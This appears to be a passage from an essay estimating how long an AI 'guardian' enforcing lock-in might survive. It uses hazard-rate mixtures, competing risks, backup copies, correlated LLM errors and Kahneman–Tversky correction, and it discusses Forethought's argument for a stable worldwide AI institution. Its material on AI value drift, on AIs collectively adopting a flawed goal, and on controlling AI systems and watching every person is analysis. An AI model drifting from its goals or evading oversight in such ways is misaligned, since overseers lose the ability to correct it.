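In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney applies the argument to spending. Longtermism is the view that what we should do depends mainly on effects on the far future. Tarsney compares giving a million dollars to global health programmes with giving it to pandemic prevention research. The research might save civilisation, but that benefit would last only until a later event cancelled it. Another catastrophe could destroy civilisation anyway, or a new civilisation could arise that would have replaced ours if we had died out.

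Tarsney finds the yearly rate of these events very hard to estimate, partly because plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise span more than 200 powers of ten. He is fairly confident that the yearly rate is below 1 in 100 but sees no clear reason to exclude 1 in 10²⁰.

The rate matters a great deal in Tarsney's model of a civilisation that spreads to other stars. The research is worth about 0.03% as much as the health programmes at a rate of 1 in 1,000 per year, and 47 million times as much at a rate of one in a million. Instead of choosing a rate, he argues that anyone should give the expansion model at least a 1 in 1,000 chance and, if that model is right, give at least the same chance to a rate of one in a million or lower. Multiplying these minimum chances gives a probability of one in a million, which is enough to make the research about 47 times as valuable as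 the health programmes.

He also notes that uncertainty about a constant rate has the same effect as a rate that declines over time, because the longer no cancelling event happens, the more likely it is that the rate is low.

### When a small weight carries the conclusion

Tarsney is uneasy about this kind of result. The case for the research could depend on assumptions with a joint probability of around 1 in 10¹⁸ or less, and many people doubt that anyone should base decisions on chances that small. The guardian mixture raises a similar worry. Its survival estimate for 10,000 years depends entirely on the 10% weight on species, which might be little more than a guess.

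The problem is less severe for a survival probability because it can't exceed 100%. If the most durable class has a weight of one in a million, it can add at most one in a million to the guardian's chance of surviving. But in Tarsney's calculation, a large enough benefit can make up for almost any small probability.

A guardian's mean life has no such limit. Suppose the forecaster moves 0.1% of the weight from companies to a class with a hazard rate of 1 in 10 billion per year. The chance of lasting a million years rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the mean life rises from about 100,000 years to about 10 million. It is therefore safer to report the chance of surviving for stated periods than the mean life.

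Very low estimates need support too. To give a guardian less than a one in a million chance of lasting 10,000 years, a forecaster using this mixture would have to assign the species rate a probability below about one in a million. That would require very strong evidence that a guardian couldn't be so durable. Using the arithmetic mean of the hazard rates gives a far lower chance of survival without requiring the forecaster to justify such confidence.

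Nobody has measured the 10% weight on species. A weight of 1% would make the chance of lasting a million years 0.37%, and a weight of 30% would make it 11%. The choice among recorded mammal extinction rates affects the result less. With the weight kept at 10%, the lowest rate gives a 9.8% chance and the highest gives 1.7%. A good argument about whether a guardian resembles a species would therefore help more than better fossil data.

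Tarsney's use of minimum probabilities might help. A forecaster who can't justify exactly 10% may still think that anything below 1% would be overconfident, which would put the guardian's chance of lasting 10,000 years at about 1% or more. But people can disagree even about minimums. One reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested that some of its more optimistic assumptions about space settlement might have a probability as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considered overconfident.

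The result also depends on the durable class staying durable. Weitzman noted a similar limit for interest rates. If low rates can last for a very long time but not forever, the result holds for distant centuries but fails for later millennia.

Vaupel and Yashin describe a model that shows how much this could matter for a guardian. Sturdy members of a population become frail at a constant rate and never recover. If that rate is smaller than the gap between the two groups' hazard rates, the population's hazard rate settles at the sturdy members' hazard rate plus the rate at which they become frail. Making the frail members somewhat safer doesn't change this long-run rate.

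Suppose a guardian that starts out as durable as a species has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of becoming only as durable as a state. Its long-run hazard rate would be about 1 in 10,000 per year, a hundred times the rate for species. With the original weights, the chance of lasting 10,000 years would fall from 9.9% to about 4%, and the chance of lasting a million years would be almost zero.

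## Adding up failure causes instead of averaging classes

A guardian could be a machine, an institution and a ruling power at the same time, whereas a mixture assumes it will be like only one reference class, such as companies, states or species. The guardian's hardware could break down, its aims could drift, and people could overthrow it. Any of these would end the protection.

Competing risks is a model in which several causes of failure act at once. To last until time T, the guardian has to survive every cause. If the causes are independent, the chance of doing so is the product of the separate survival probabilities:

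S(T) = exp(−λ₁T) × exp(−λ₂T) × … × exp(−λₙT) = exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)T).

The hazard rates therefore add.

With the earlier rates of 0.07, 0.003 and 0.000001 per year, the sum is 0.073001 per year. This gives the guardian about a 0.07% chance of lasting a century, compared with about 40% under the mixture. The sum counts each class's rate in full, without weights, so the highest rate affects it most. In a mixture, the lowest rate has the most effect in the long run.

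Adding the rates for whole classes would overstate the failure rate, though. The company rate includes mergers and lost customers, which wouldn't threaten a guardian. Wars end both companies and states, so adding the two rates also counts some dangers twice. It makes more sense to take one set of causes from each class, such as accidents from reactors, overthrow from states and changes of purpose from constitutions.

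A mixture model suits a light bulb that came from one of two factories when nobody knows which, while a competing-risks model suits a car that can break down because of its engine or its brakes. A guardian probably needs both models, because a forecaster can be sure that several causes would threaten it without knowing how dangerous each one is.

Suppose there are two causes of failure, drifting aims and physical destruction, and the annual rate of each is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The chance of surviving either cause alone for 10,000 years is about 49.5%. If the two uncertainties are unrelated, the chance of surviving both is about 25%. If careful builders would make both rates low and careless ones would make both high, the chance is about 49%. A forecaster who averaged each cause's possible rates and then added the averages would get 0.005%.

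### Backup copies and shared causes

Adding hazard rates assumes that the causes are independent and that the first failure ends the whole system, as NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?* explains. Backup copies change the second assumption. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a technical letter on reliability, describes a parallel system, which fails only when all its components have failed. If two copies have survival probabilities R₁ and R₂, the system's is

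1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂).

If each copy of a guardian independently has a 90% chance of lasting a year, the chance that at least one lasts the year is 99% with two copies and 99.999% with five. A guardian might instead need at least three of five copies to agree, or might keep a spare switched off until another copy fails.

Over long periods, replacing lost copies matters much more than starting with many. With a constant hazard rate and no replacement, five copies last on average only 2.3 times as long as one. If each had a 0.1% chance of being lost on any day, all five would be gone after about six years on average. In the online discussion of Forethought's work on lock-in, one commenter used the same daily risk but assumed that each lost copy was replaced within a day. Under that assumption, there was a 99.96% chance that at least one of the five copies would be available at all times for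 a billion years.

The same reply dealt with random errors in computer memory. At a typical error rate, a single bit has about a 0.4% chance of staying correct for a billion years. If the computer stores every bit five times and resets each group to its majority value once a day, a whole petabyte (a million gigabytes) has a 99.99% chance of staying correct. Using both precautions takes 25 times the original storage, which is still a small amount if only a few crucial files need protection.

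These figures assume that failures are independent, which Forethought considers fair for small hardware errors but not for larger disturbances. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy of every bit stored there. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail from a single cause, as when the Fukushima tsunami disabled the backup generators.

Even rare shared causes can make a backup much less effective. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.1% of failure events in a pair of motor-driven pumps disable both pumps. The share is 1.5% for events caused by design errors, 1.9% for human errors and 3.5% for environmental causes. Suppose each pump fails once in 1,000 attempts to start it. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail once in a million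 attempts. If 1.1% of failure events disabled both, they would fail together about 20 times as often.

Failures from shared causes can become less common. Ma and colleagues count about 33 common-cause failures a year in US nuclear plants from 1997 to 2001 and about three a year from 2017 to 2020. But most of these failures were only partial and the plants had many chances to learn from them, while a guardian might not survive its first serious one.

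For a guardian, flaws in reasoning may be a more important shared cause of failure than floods or broken pumps. Programmers have tried to protect against such flaws by writing several versions of a program and taking the majority answer. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote software for the same missile-defence task, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

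Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They ran 48 programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. One common mistake was using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

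Voting improves reliability less when the voters are copies of one system. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared the reliability gained by voting among programs with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of that gain, but only 24% when the same AI model had written all five. Failures also coincided more on unusual inputs, such as the largest size a problem allowed. This is a problem for a guardian, which would most need independent opinions in situations nobody had anticipated.

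AI models share errors outside programming too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

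It is unclear whether better models will share fewer errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. The first study measured failed programming tests, and the second measured matching wrong answers. A superintelligence might also be built very differently from these models, so the results are a reason not to assume that failures are independent, but they are not an estimate of a guardian's failure rate.

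### Removing the causes that ended states

A forecaster can also start from one class's hazard rate and subtract the part due to causes that wouldn't apply to a guardian. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the most detailed argument of this kind, which Forethought published. It filled a gap that Holden Karnofsky had pointed out in his own work. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years one of the weakest points in his series, because he had only informal notes by Riedel to support it.

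Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that made past states unstable, one of which is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreigners can also destabilise a state without invading. Japan had almost given up guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. An institution that covered the whole world would face no foreign intervention, at least on Earth.

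Ageing and death are another cause of failure, because a new leader or a new generation of voters may want different things from the last. AI systems don't have to age, and having copies in many places would protect them from assassination.

New technology can also change people's values or shift power to those who already hold different ones. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once people had invented every major technology. It might end much earlier if one institution were so dominant that no invention could help a weak rival overtake it.

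Internal rebellion is the remaining source on the list. In some coups, soldiers or police turn against the government or stand aside while others do. That couldn't happen if loyal AI systems did the work of soldiers and police. Other rebels succeed even though the security forces oppose them, which would be much harder against an institution with far more AI systems than there were people. Forethought thinks such an institution would have the resources to assign a human-level AI to watch every person, though it doubts that much surveillance would be necessary.

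Removing these causes would not stop the AI systems' aims from drifting as they learn, and error correction protects only the stored record of the original goals. Forethought suggests several remedies for drift. The institution could restart an AI from its original state to judge each difficult case, or brief many copies differently and let them discuss the answer. It could also reset working systems often and have less-experienced copies supervise those that have learned more. At the extreme, it could ban any research that might change the systems' values, or halt technological progress.

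Forethought considers its arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid. It is less sure that builders could align the AI and keep its aims from drifting. It is especially confident that people could build a civilisation that stayed stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because such a civilisation could choose to stagnate. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, it thinks a society that stays stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and that the probability is at least 20%.

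That 20% concerns whether people could build such a society, given enough effort. A forecaster who accepts the figure might give the builders of a guardian a one in ten chance of achieving a trillion-year design, if one is possible. The guardian would then have a 2% chance of being that durable. How much of the future's value a method would waste also affects how likely anybody is to try it. As a commenter on the report pointed out, a method of lock-in that wasted 99% of that value would still count as feasible.

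### A worked example

Suppose a state has a hazard rate of 0.003 per year, which is within the recorded range. The table divides this rate among four causes and reduces each by a different amount. The shares and reductions are invented. "Environment" covers disasters such as droughts and epidemics. The table omits changes in values because a state whose values change is usually recorded as the same state.

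| Cause | Share of a state's rate | Rate for a state | Reduction for a guardian | Rate for a guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 40% | 0.0012 | 100% | 0 |
| Overthrow | 30% | 0.0009 | 99% | 0.000009 |
| Succession | 20% | 0.0006 | 90% | 0.00006 |
| Environment | 10% | 0.0003 | 90% | 0.00003 |
| Total | 100% | 0.003 | about 97% | about 0.0001 |

The half-life rises from about 230 years to about 7,000. Most of the remaining risk comes from succession, which for a guardian might mean replacing one version of the AI with another. Removing overthrow completely would extend the half-life only to about 7,700 years, but removing succession would extend it to nearly 18,000. Designers therefore gain most by reducing the largest remaining risk, which may be a cause that ended few states.

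A half-life of a million years would require the total rate to fall by a factor of about 4,300. Even if all the other causes disappeared, the designers would still have to reduce the succession risk by almost 99.9%. It is hard to imagine what evidence could distinguish a 99.9% reduction from a 99% one before the guardian had been running for a very long time.

Natural disasters might set a limit too. Forethought cites an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for natural existential risk this century, or roughly 1 in a million per year. That rate alone would give a half-life of about 690,000 years. Forethought expects an AI civilisation to do far better, since it could run on nuclear power or stored energy while dust blocked the sun, and could probably deflect asteroids. A guardian's task is harder because it would also have to keep people alive, so it would fail if an eruption killed everyone but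 left the computers running.

### Causes that interact

Removing one cause of failure may extend survival less than people expect. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, cited by Forethought, found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. On the 80,000 Hours podcast (2018), Sandberg put the average rule at roughly 12 years and explained that relatively few dictators die at home in bed. Most lose power to the people around them. In an earlier episode, the economist Bryan Caplan thought it 80% likely that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if his efforts to become immortal had succeeded.

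The two estimates may not conflict, since Stalin was far better at holding on to power than the average dictator. Caplan has also argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. If so, ageing might have little effect on how long dictators rule but a large effect on what their governments do afterwards. A guardian also fails if its aims change, so Sandberg's figure may understate how much a guardian would gain from not ageing.

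Sandberg's result is compatible with independent causes, because removing one danger leaves the others in place. *Alternation through Death* (2018), a study of 160 countries between 1960 and 2008, provides better evidence that causes interact. Violent rebellion was less likely in dictatorships with older leaders, while in democracies the leader's age made no such difference. The study's explanation is that opponents of an old dictator can wait for him to die. Opponents of an unageing ruler would have no reason to wait, so ending the risk from succession might increase the risk of rebellion.

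In the worked example, this would hardly matter. If twice as many people tried to overthrow the guardian, the total rate would rise by less than a tenth, because the guardian is assumed to stop almost all of them. It would matter much more if the reductions failed together. The low rates for conquest, overthrow and succession all depend on the AI systems staying loyal. If they don't, several of the original risks could return at once, and a forecaster needs to allow for that possibility separately.

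### Causes missing from the list

Forethought acknowledges that its four sources of instability overlap and don't cover everything. It uses them only to argue that past instability is weak evidence against future stability. Calculating a hazard rate is more ambitious and much more sensitive to omissions. Suppose the four causes in the example account for only 95% of state failures, and nothing reduces the other 5%. The unlisted causes would then add 0.00015 per year to the hazard rate, more than all the listed ones together, and cut the half-life from 7,000 years to about 2,800. Nuclear engineers also add up the failure causes they can think of, and they have had the same problem with much simpler systems.

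A total that starts from the record of states includes the causes of state failure that nobody listed, but not causes that no state has ever faced. Adding one such cause, with a rate of 0.0001 per year, would halve the guardian's half-life in the example to about 3,500 years.

Forethought suggests some possible causes of failure. Its main uncertainty about protecting a dominant institution from rebels is cybersecurity, since a hack that would do limited damage in a decentralised world might cause worldwide problems in a centralised one. Alien civilisations could be at least as powerful as the institution, but they probably wouldn't appear for billions of years.

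Drifting aims seem more urgent. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that drift in today's AI agents is hard to catch because it builds up from actions that each look reasonable. A check at the end of a task may find the problem only after the agent has done a lot of work. A guardian's task has no end, so its supervisors would have to notice the drift as it happened.

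*Until the stars burn out*, a LessWrong post, gives lock-in a decay rate and argues that the smartest AI wouldn't necessarily have the lowest one. It draws a comparison with factory farming, which people might end because technology makes it unnecessary or because they decide it conflicts with their values. A guardian could likewise reconsider its task after understanding something new.

It could also reconsider because of a mistake. A commenter on Forethought's report imagined a civilisation that has locked in the goal of producing as much happiness as possible. One of its AIs finds a seemingly convincing argument for a more efficient method, but the argument exploits a flaw in the AI's reasoning, and the method produces something other than happiness. All the other AIs have the same flaw, so they accept the argument too. The commenter doubted that anyone could design a filter to block all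 such arguments. They added that a ban on philosophy would be hard to separate from a ban on technology, because using new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

Forethought's side replied that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AIs review each argument. Forethought's side also mentioned restricting most of the civilisation's AIs to narrow jobs, but called this a bad idea. Repeating the reasoning would catch errors that depend on the order in which an AI hears the evidence, but not a flaw that every copy shares. The programming experiments suggest that a guardian made of several different AI designs would be better protected, but its builders would have to align each design separately.

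## Adjusting the estimate for what is special about a guardian

A pooled estimate treats a guardian as a typical member of its reference classes, but a forecaster may know of ways in which it differs. Forethought's argument that a worldwide AI institution would avoid most of what brought down past states is an inside view of this kind. Suppose the reference classes give a hazard rate of about 0.003 per year, roughly the rate for states, while someone who has studied the guardian's design estimates 1 in a billion per year. The first rate implies a half-life of about 220 years and the second about 690 million years. The final estimate depends on how far the forecaster moves from the first rate towards the second.

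### Regression towards the class average

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, proposed a procedure for this. They had noticed that people match their predictions to their impressions. An editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of recent novels will predict sales in the top 5%. But sales depend on much besides what impresses an editor, so the best prediction lies somewhere between the impression and the average. The procedure has five steps:

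1. Choose a reference class with known outcomes, such as recent novels of the same type.
2. Estimate the average and the spread of outcomes in the class. Here the average novel sells 4,000 copies.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the particulars of the case. The editor guesses 12,000 copies.
4. Judge the predictability, ρ, which is the correlation between such guesses and what actually happens. It is 0 if the guesses are useless and 1 if they are perfect.
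5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average).

Few editors know their own ρ, so Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the editor could correctly predict which of two manuscripts will sell more. If the editor would be right 80% of the time, a rough estimate of ρ is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected sales estimate is then 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

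For a guardian, it makes sense to apply the formula to the base-10 logarithm of the hazard rate, because forecasters are likely to be wrong by a factor rather than a fixed amount. The logarithm is −2.5 for the class and −9 for the inside view, a difference of −6.5. With a predictability of 0.2, the corrected logarithm is −2.5 + 0.2 × (−6.5) = −3.8, which gives a half-life of about 4,400 years. With a predictability of 0.8, it is −7.7, which gives a half-life of about 35 million years.

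Kahneman and Tversky's second formula gives the remaining uncertainty. If a range of width c covers 90% of the class, the range for the particular case should have a width of c × √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the predictability. A predictability of 0.4 therefore narrows the range by only 8%. The table applies both formulas, assuming that the logarithms in the class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, close to the 2.1 found earlier for five recorded classes. A rate of 7 in 10 million per year gives an even chance of lasting a million years.

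| Predictability | Corrected hazard rate per year | Half-life | Chance that the true rate is 7 in 10 million or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 in 1,000 | 220 years | 3% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 4,400 years | 11% |
| 0.4 | 8 in 1 million | 87,000 years | 28% |
| 0.6 | 4 in 10 million | 1.7 million years | 56% |
| 0.8 | 2 in 100 million | 35 million years | 90% |

To justify an estimated half-life of a million years, the forecaster needs a predictability of about 0.56, which means correctly picking the longer-lasting of two guardian-like systems about 78% of the time. Nobody knows whether anyone can do this, because there are no past guardians to test it on.

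As a fallback, Kahneman and Tversky suggest placing the problem on a scale of familiar prediction problems, from tomorrow's temperature, which forecasters predict well, to stock prices, which they hardly predict. Any particular place on that scale would be hard to defend for a guardian.

People are also tempted to rate themselves too generously on the scale, since experts tend to remember the times a strong first impression turned out to be right.

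The inside view may also need correcting before it goes into the formula. Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing how unusual the case looks with how unusual the predicted outcome would be. In the class assumed here, a rate of 1 in a billion would make the guardian more durable than all but about 1 in 1,700 members. If the forecaster thinks that one in twenty members would look equally durable, the matching rate is about 1.6 in a million. With that rate, even a predictability of 0.8 gives a half-life of about 94,000 years instead of 35 million.

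Kahneman and Tversky concede that some problems, such as predicting the date of a cure for leukaemia, are "essentially unique", and that an expert then has to rely on the particulars. In such cases it can help to predict a different quantity. For example, development projects in different industries can be compared by their percentage overruns, though not sensibly by their costs. For a guardian, a forecaster could ask by what factor designers underestimate the failure rates of very safe systems. The observed rate of reactor accidents was roughly 700 to 5,000 times what the makers of three modern designs had predicted. The same error would raise a predicted annual failure rate of 1 in a billion to between 7 in 10 million and 5 in a million, which gives a half-life of between 140,000 and a million years. One industry is a very small class, and most of its accidents happened in older reactors,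 but this comparison at least uses a measured error.

An expert might object that regression almost never predicts an exceptional outcome, and a guardian is supposed to be exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky answer that a fallible forecaster can identify the few real exceptions only by wrongly predicting many others. That answer applies to long runs of forecasts, and there might be only one guardian. It still has some force for people deciding whether to give up their other defences, since they would be badly harmed if they did so because of a false prediction that the guardian would last. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure.

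### Likelihood ratios and double counting

A forecaster can instead adjust for one feature at a time, using Bayes's rule in the form

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a durable system would have the feature, divided by the chance that a fragile one would. Suppose a forecaster gives a guardian a 10% chance of being as durable as a species, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns that it will have copies on every continent. If 60% of durable systems and 10% of fragile ones are that widely spread, the likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying the odds by 6 gives 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. If species have a hazard rate of 1 in a million per year, this raises the guardian's chance of lasting a million years from 3.7% to about 15%.

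That calculation is right only if the original 10% didn't already reflect the copies, and it very likely did. A common reason for comparing a guardian to a species is that both survive by replacing their members. If the forecaster had ignored the copies, the starting chance might have been 1.8%, or odds of 1 to 54. Counting the copies once raises that to 10%, and counting them a second time produces the 40%.

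The same mistake is possible with Kahneman and Tversky's formula. Height predicts basketball skill well among students at a school, but much less well among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Likewise, if every member of a class can replace its parts, that ability doesn't help predict which members will last longest, and its likelihood ratio within the class is 1. Predictability has to describe how well the forecaster can tell members of the chosen class apart, so a narrower, better-matched class should usually need a smaller adjustment.

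Features can also overlap. Someone might list five advantages of a guardian, such as loyal security forces and the absence of succession crises, and give each a likelihood ratio of 3, which together would multiply the odds by 243. But if all five depend on the AI staying aligned, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. For constitutions, researchers could estimate the ratios by counting how often a feature occurs among long-lived and short-lived ones. For a guardian, the ratios are guesses, and multiplying several guesses can produce a very confident estimate from little evidence.

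### Combining first and adjusting afterwards

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommended a looser procedure in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013). The forecaster combines several reference classes, weighted by relevance, and then adjusts the result if the details of the case give good reason to. His example is choosing a restaurant in San Francisco. Online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food all favor a Thai restaurant. Then somebody hands the diner a fruit that makes sour foods taste sweet for about an hour. None of the earlier evidence accounts for this, so the diner should adjust the prediction of which restaurant will be most enjoyable.

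The adjustment works because people understand what the fruit does. Some facts about a guardian are nearly as clear, for example, that it has no customers to lose. We know much less about whether its aims would drift over ten thousand years of learning, so an adjustment for drift would have a much weaker basis.

Muehlhauser also gives a case where an inside view beat a long trend. The speed of individual computer processors had risen for decades, through several changes of technology, and simple extrapolation suggested that it would keep rising. An inside view based on physics suggested that heat and energy use would stop the rise around 2005, and it did stall in 2004. One reader suspected that this account benefited from hindsight. A researcher who checked the semiconductor industry's old planning reports found that engineers had identified the main obstacles well in advance, with accurate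 timing, but found nobody who had predicted that the obstacles would stop progress. The industry's targets for processor speed stayed far too high for years. This suggests that people can know about a mechanism and still misjudge how much weight to give it.

Yudkowsky recommends a "weak inside view" for things without precedent. The forecaster considers the causes at work but draws only "loose qualitative conclusions", and only where the support strongly favors one side. For a guardian, that might justify saying it would last longer than a typical listed company, but not giving it a failure rate of 1 in a billion.

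Even a loose conclusion, such as ruling out one reference class, can change a pooled estimate. The earlier mixture gave companies 50% of the weight, states 40% and species 10%. If the forecaster rules out companies and keeps the other weights in proportion, states get 80% and species 20%. The chance of lasting a thousand years doubles from 12% to 24%, and the chance of lasting a million years from 3.7% to 7.4%. These changes are modest compared with those a precise inside view can produce.

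Hanson, who argued with Yudkowsky over reference classes for the singularity, is warier of new concepts in unfamiliar territory. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. He prefers categories that researchers have already found useful on nearby problems. By that standard, wear, common-cause failure and succession are acceptable concepts for thinking about a guardian, while "value drift in a superintelligence" has not yet been shown to be useful. Yudkowsky answers that the familiar categories may leave out whatever is new about the case, and both worries seem right to me.

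 Muehlhauser's own advice is to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that somebody chose it.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wanted to go further. In 2021 he complained that people had stretched "outside view" to cover extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. They used "inside view" almost as freely, and he listed one well-known model of AI timelines under both terms. The research that earned the outside view its good reputation was about reference classes, and Kokotajlo thought the other methods had gained undeserved credibility by sharing the name. He asked people to drop both terms and name the method they were using.

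Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling everything "reference class forecasting" instead. Another commenter thought that most intellectuals still pay too little attention to outside views, and that the remedy for bad uses was to criticise them. Kokotajlo's request is still useful here, because "On the outside view, a guardian would soon fail" could mean that half of all empires fell within about two centuries, which others can check against data, or only that the whole idea sounds far-fetched.

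### Allowing for flawed arguments

An inside view usually rests on an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the argument implies a very small risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report can give only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning holds. Suppose this is 1 in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in the reasoning is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken.

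Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. One analysis of whether a particle collider could produce dangerous "strange matter" put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far higher than the risk it was meant to measure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability of a black-hole disaster at a later collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Hardly any human argument could be reliable enough to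 support a number that small.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail. Its theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew about radioactivity. Its model may leave something out, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium and got an explosion of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. The calculation may also contain a mistake. For a guardian, the theory would include an account of how an AI's values change as it learns, and the model would include a list of possible causes of failure. If the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model has a 90% chance of being adequate given that the theory is, and the calculation has a 99% chance of being correct, then the argument has about an 80% chance of being sound.

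Suppose that such an argument implies a hazard rate of 1 in a billion per year, and that the rate is 0.003 if the argument fails. The risk of failure in the first year is

0.8 × 0.000000001 + 0.2 × 0.003 ≈ 0.0006,

about 600,000 times what the argument implies. Over longer periods, the forecaster should average the survival probabilities, as in any mixture. The table compares this with taking the argument at face value and with treating 0.0006 as a constant rate.

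| Period | Argument taken at face value | 20% chance that the argument is flawed | Constant rate of 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99999% | 95% | 94% |
| 1,000 years | 99.9999% | 81% | 55% |
| 10,000 years | 99.999% | 80% | 0.2% |
| 1 million years | 99.9% | 80% | practically nil |

The guardian's chance of lasting a million years can't exceed about 80%, the chance that the argument is sound, however low a failure rate the argument implies. Lowering that rate from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, while raising the chance that the argument is sound to 90% would add ten points. People who want a more reassuring estimate therefore have more to gain from checking the argument than from refining the design on paper.

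Under this allowance for error, an argument with only a 20% chance of being sound would still give a guardian a 20% chance of lasting a million years. With a predictability of 0.2, Kahneman and Tversky's formula gives a corrected rate at which the guardian has practically no chance of lasting that long, although the spread around that rate leaves an 11% chance that the true rate is low enough to give it even odds. Their formula suits an estimate that is probably off by some factor, while Ord and colleagues' formula suits one that is either about right or worthless. An argument about a guardian could go wrong in either way, since it might get the speed of drift wrong by a factor of fifty or leave out whatever destroys the guardian.

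Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. But when an argument implies a risk of 1 in a billion, almost any alternative estimate is higher, so doubt will almost always raise it. The reverse is true of arguments that a guardian is bound to fail. If someone is 80% sure of an argument that it can't last a century, the remaining 20% of doubt can only raise its estimated chance of lasting that long.

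Another objection is that some doubt always remains because no argument is certain. But a second, independent argument for the same conclusion can reduce that doubt. The physicists Giddings and Mangano gave three layers of reasons why the Large Hadron Collider could not produce a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Several theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced harmful ones in nature. If they lost their charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or dense stars would have shorter lives than astronomers observe.

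Suppose two arguments for a guardian's durability each have a 20% chance of being flawed. If they are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 4%. But if half of each argument's chance of being flawed comes from a shared assumption, such as that the AI stays loyal, this common cause raises the chance that both are flawed to about 11%.

Ord and colleagues also apply the point to their own argument. Even with a 90% chance that a safety report's figure should be taken at face value, a 10% chance that their argument is right would raise an estimate of 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

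### How well these methods have predicted

The best evidence for starting from a class average comes from projects. *Guessing means*, a set of lecture notes on judgement, gives the example of the Channel Tunnel, which cost more than £10 billion when planners had expected £5 billion. Students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 55. The curriculum team in Kahneman's story and the building projects in the Homes England report fit the same pattern. These records show that people who plan from the inside are too optimistic, but not how accurate a corrected forecast would be for something that nobody has built before.

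Forecasts about AI have had a harder test. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate on short-term questions. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the participants did. The table shows the average probability each group had given to AI progress that later occurred.

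| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
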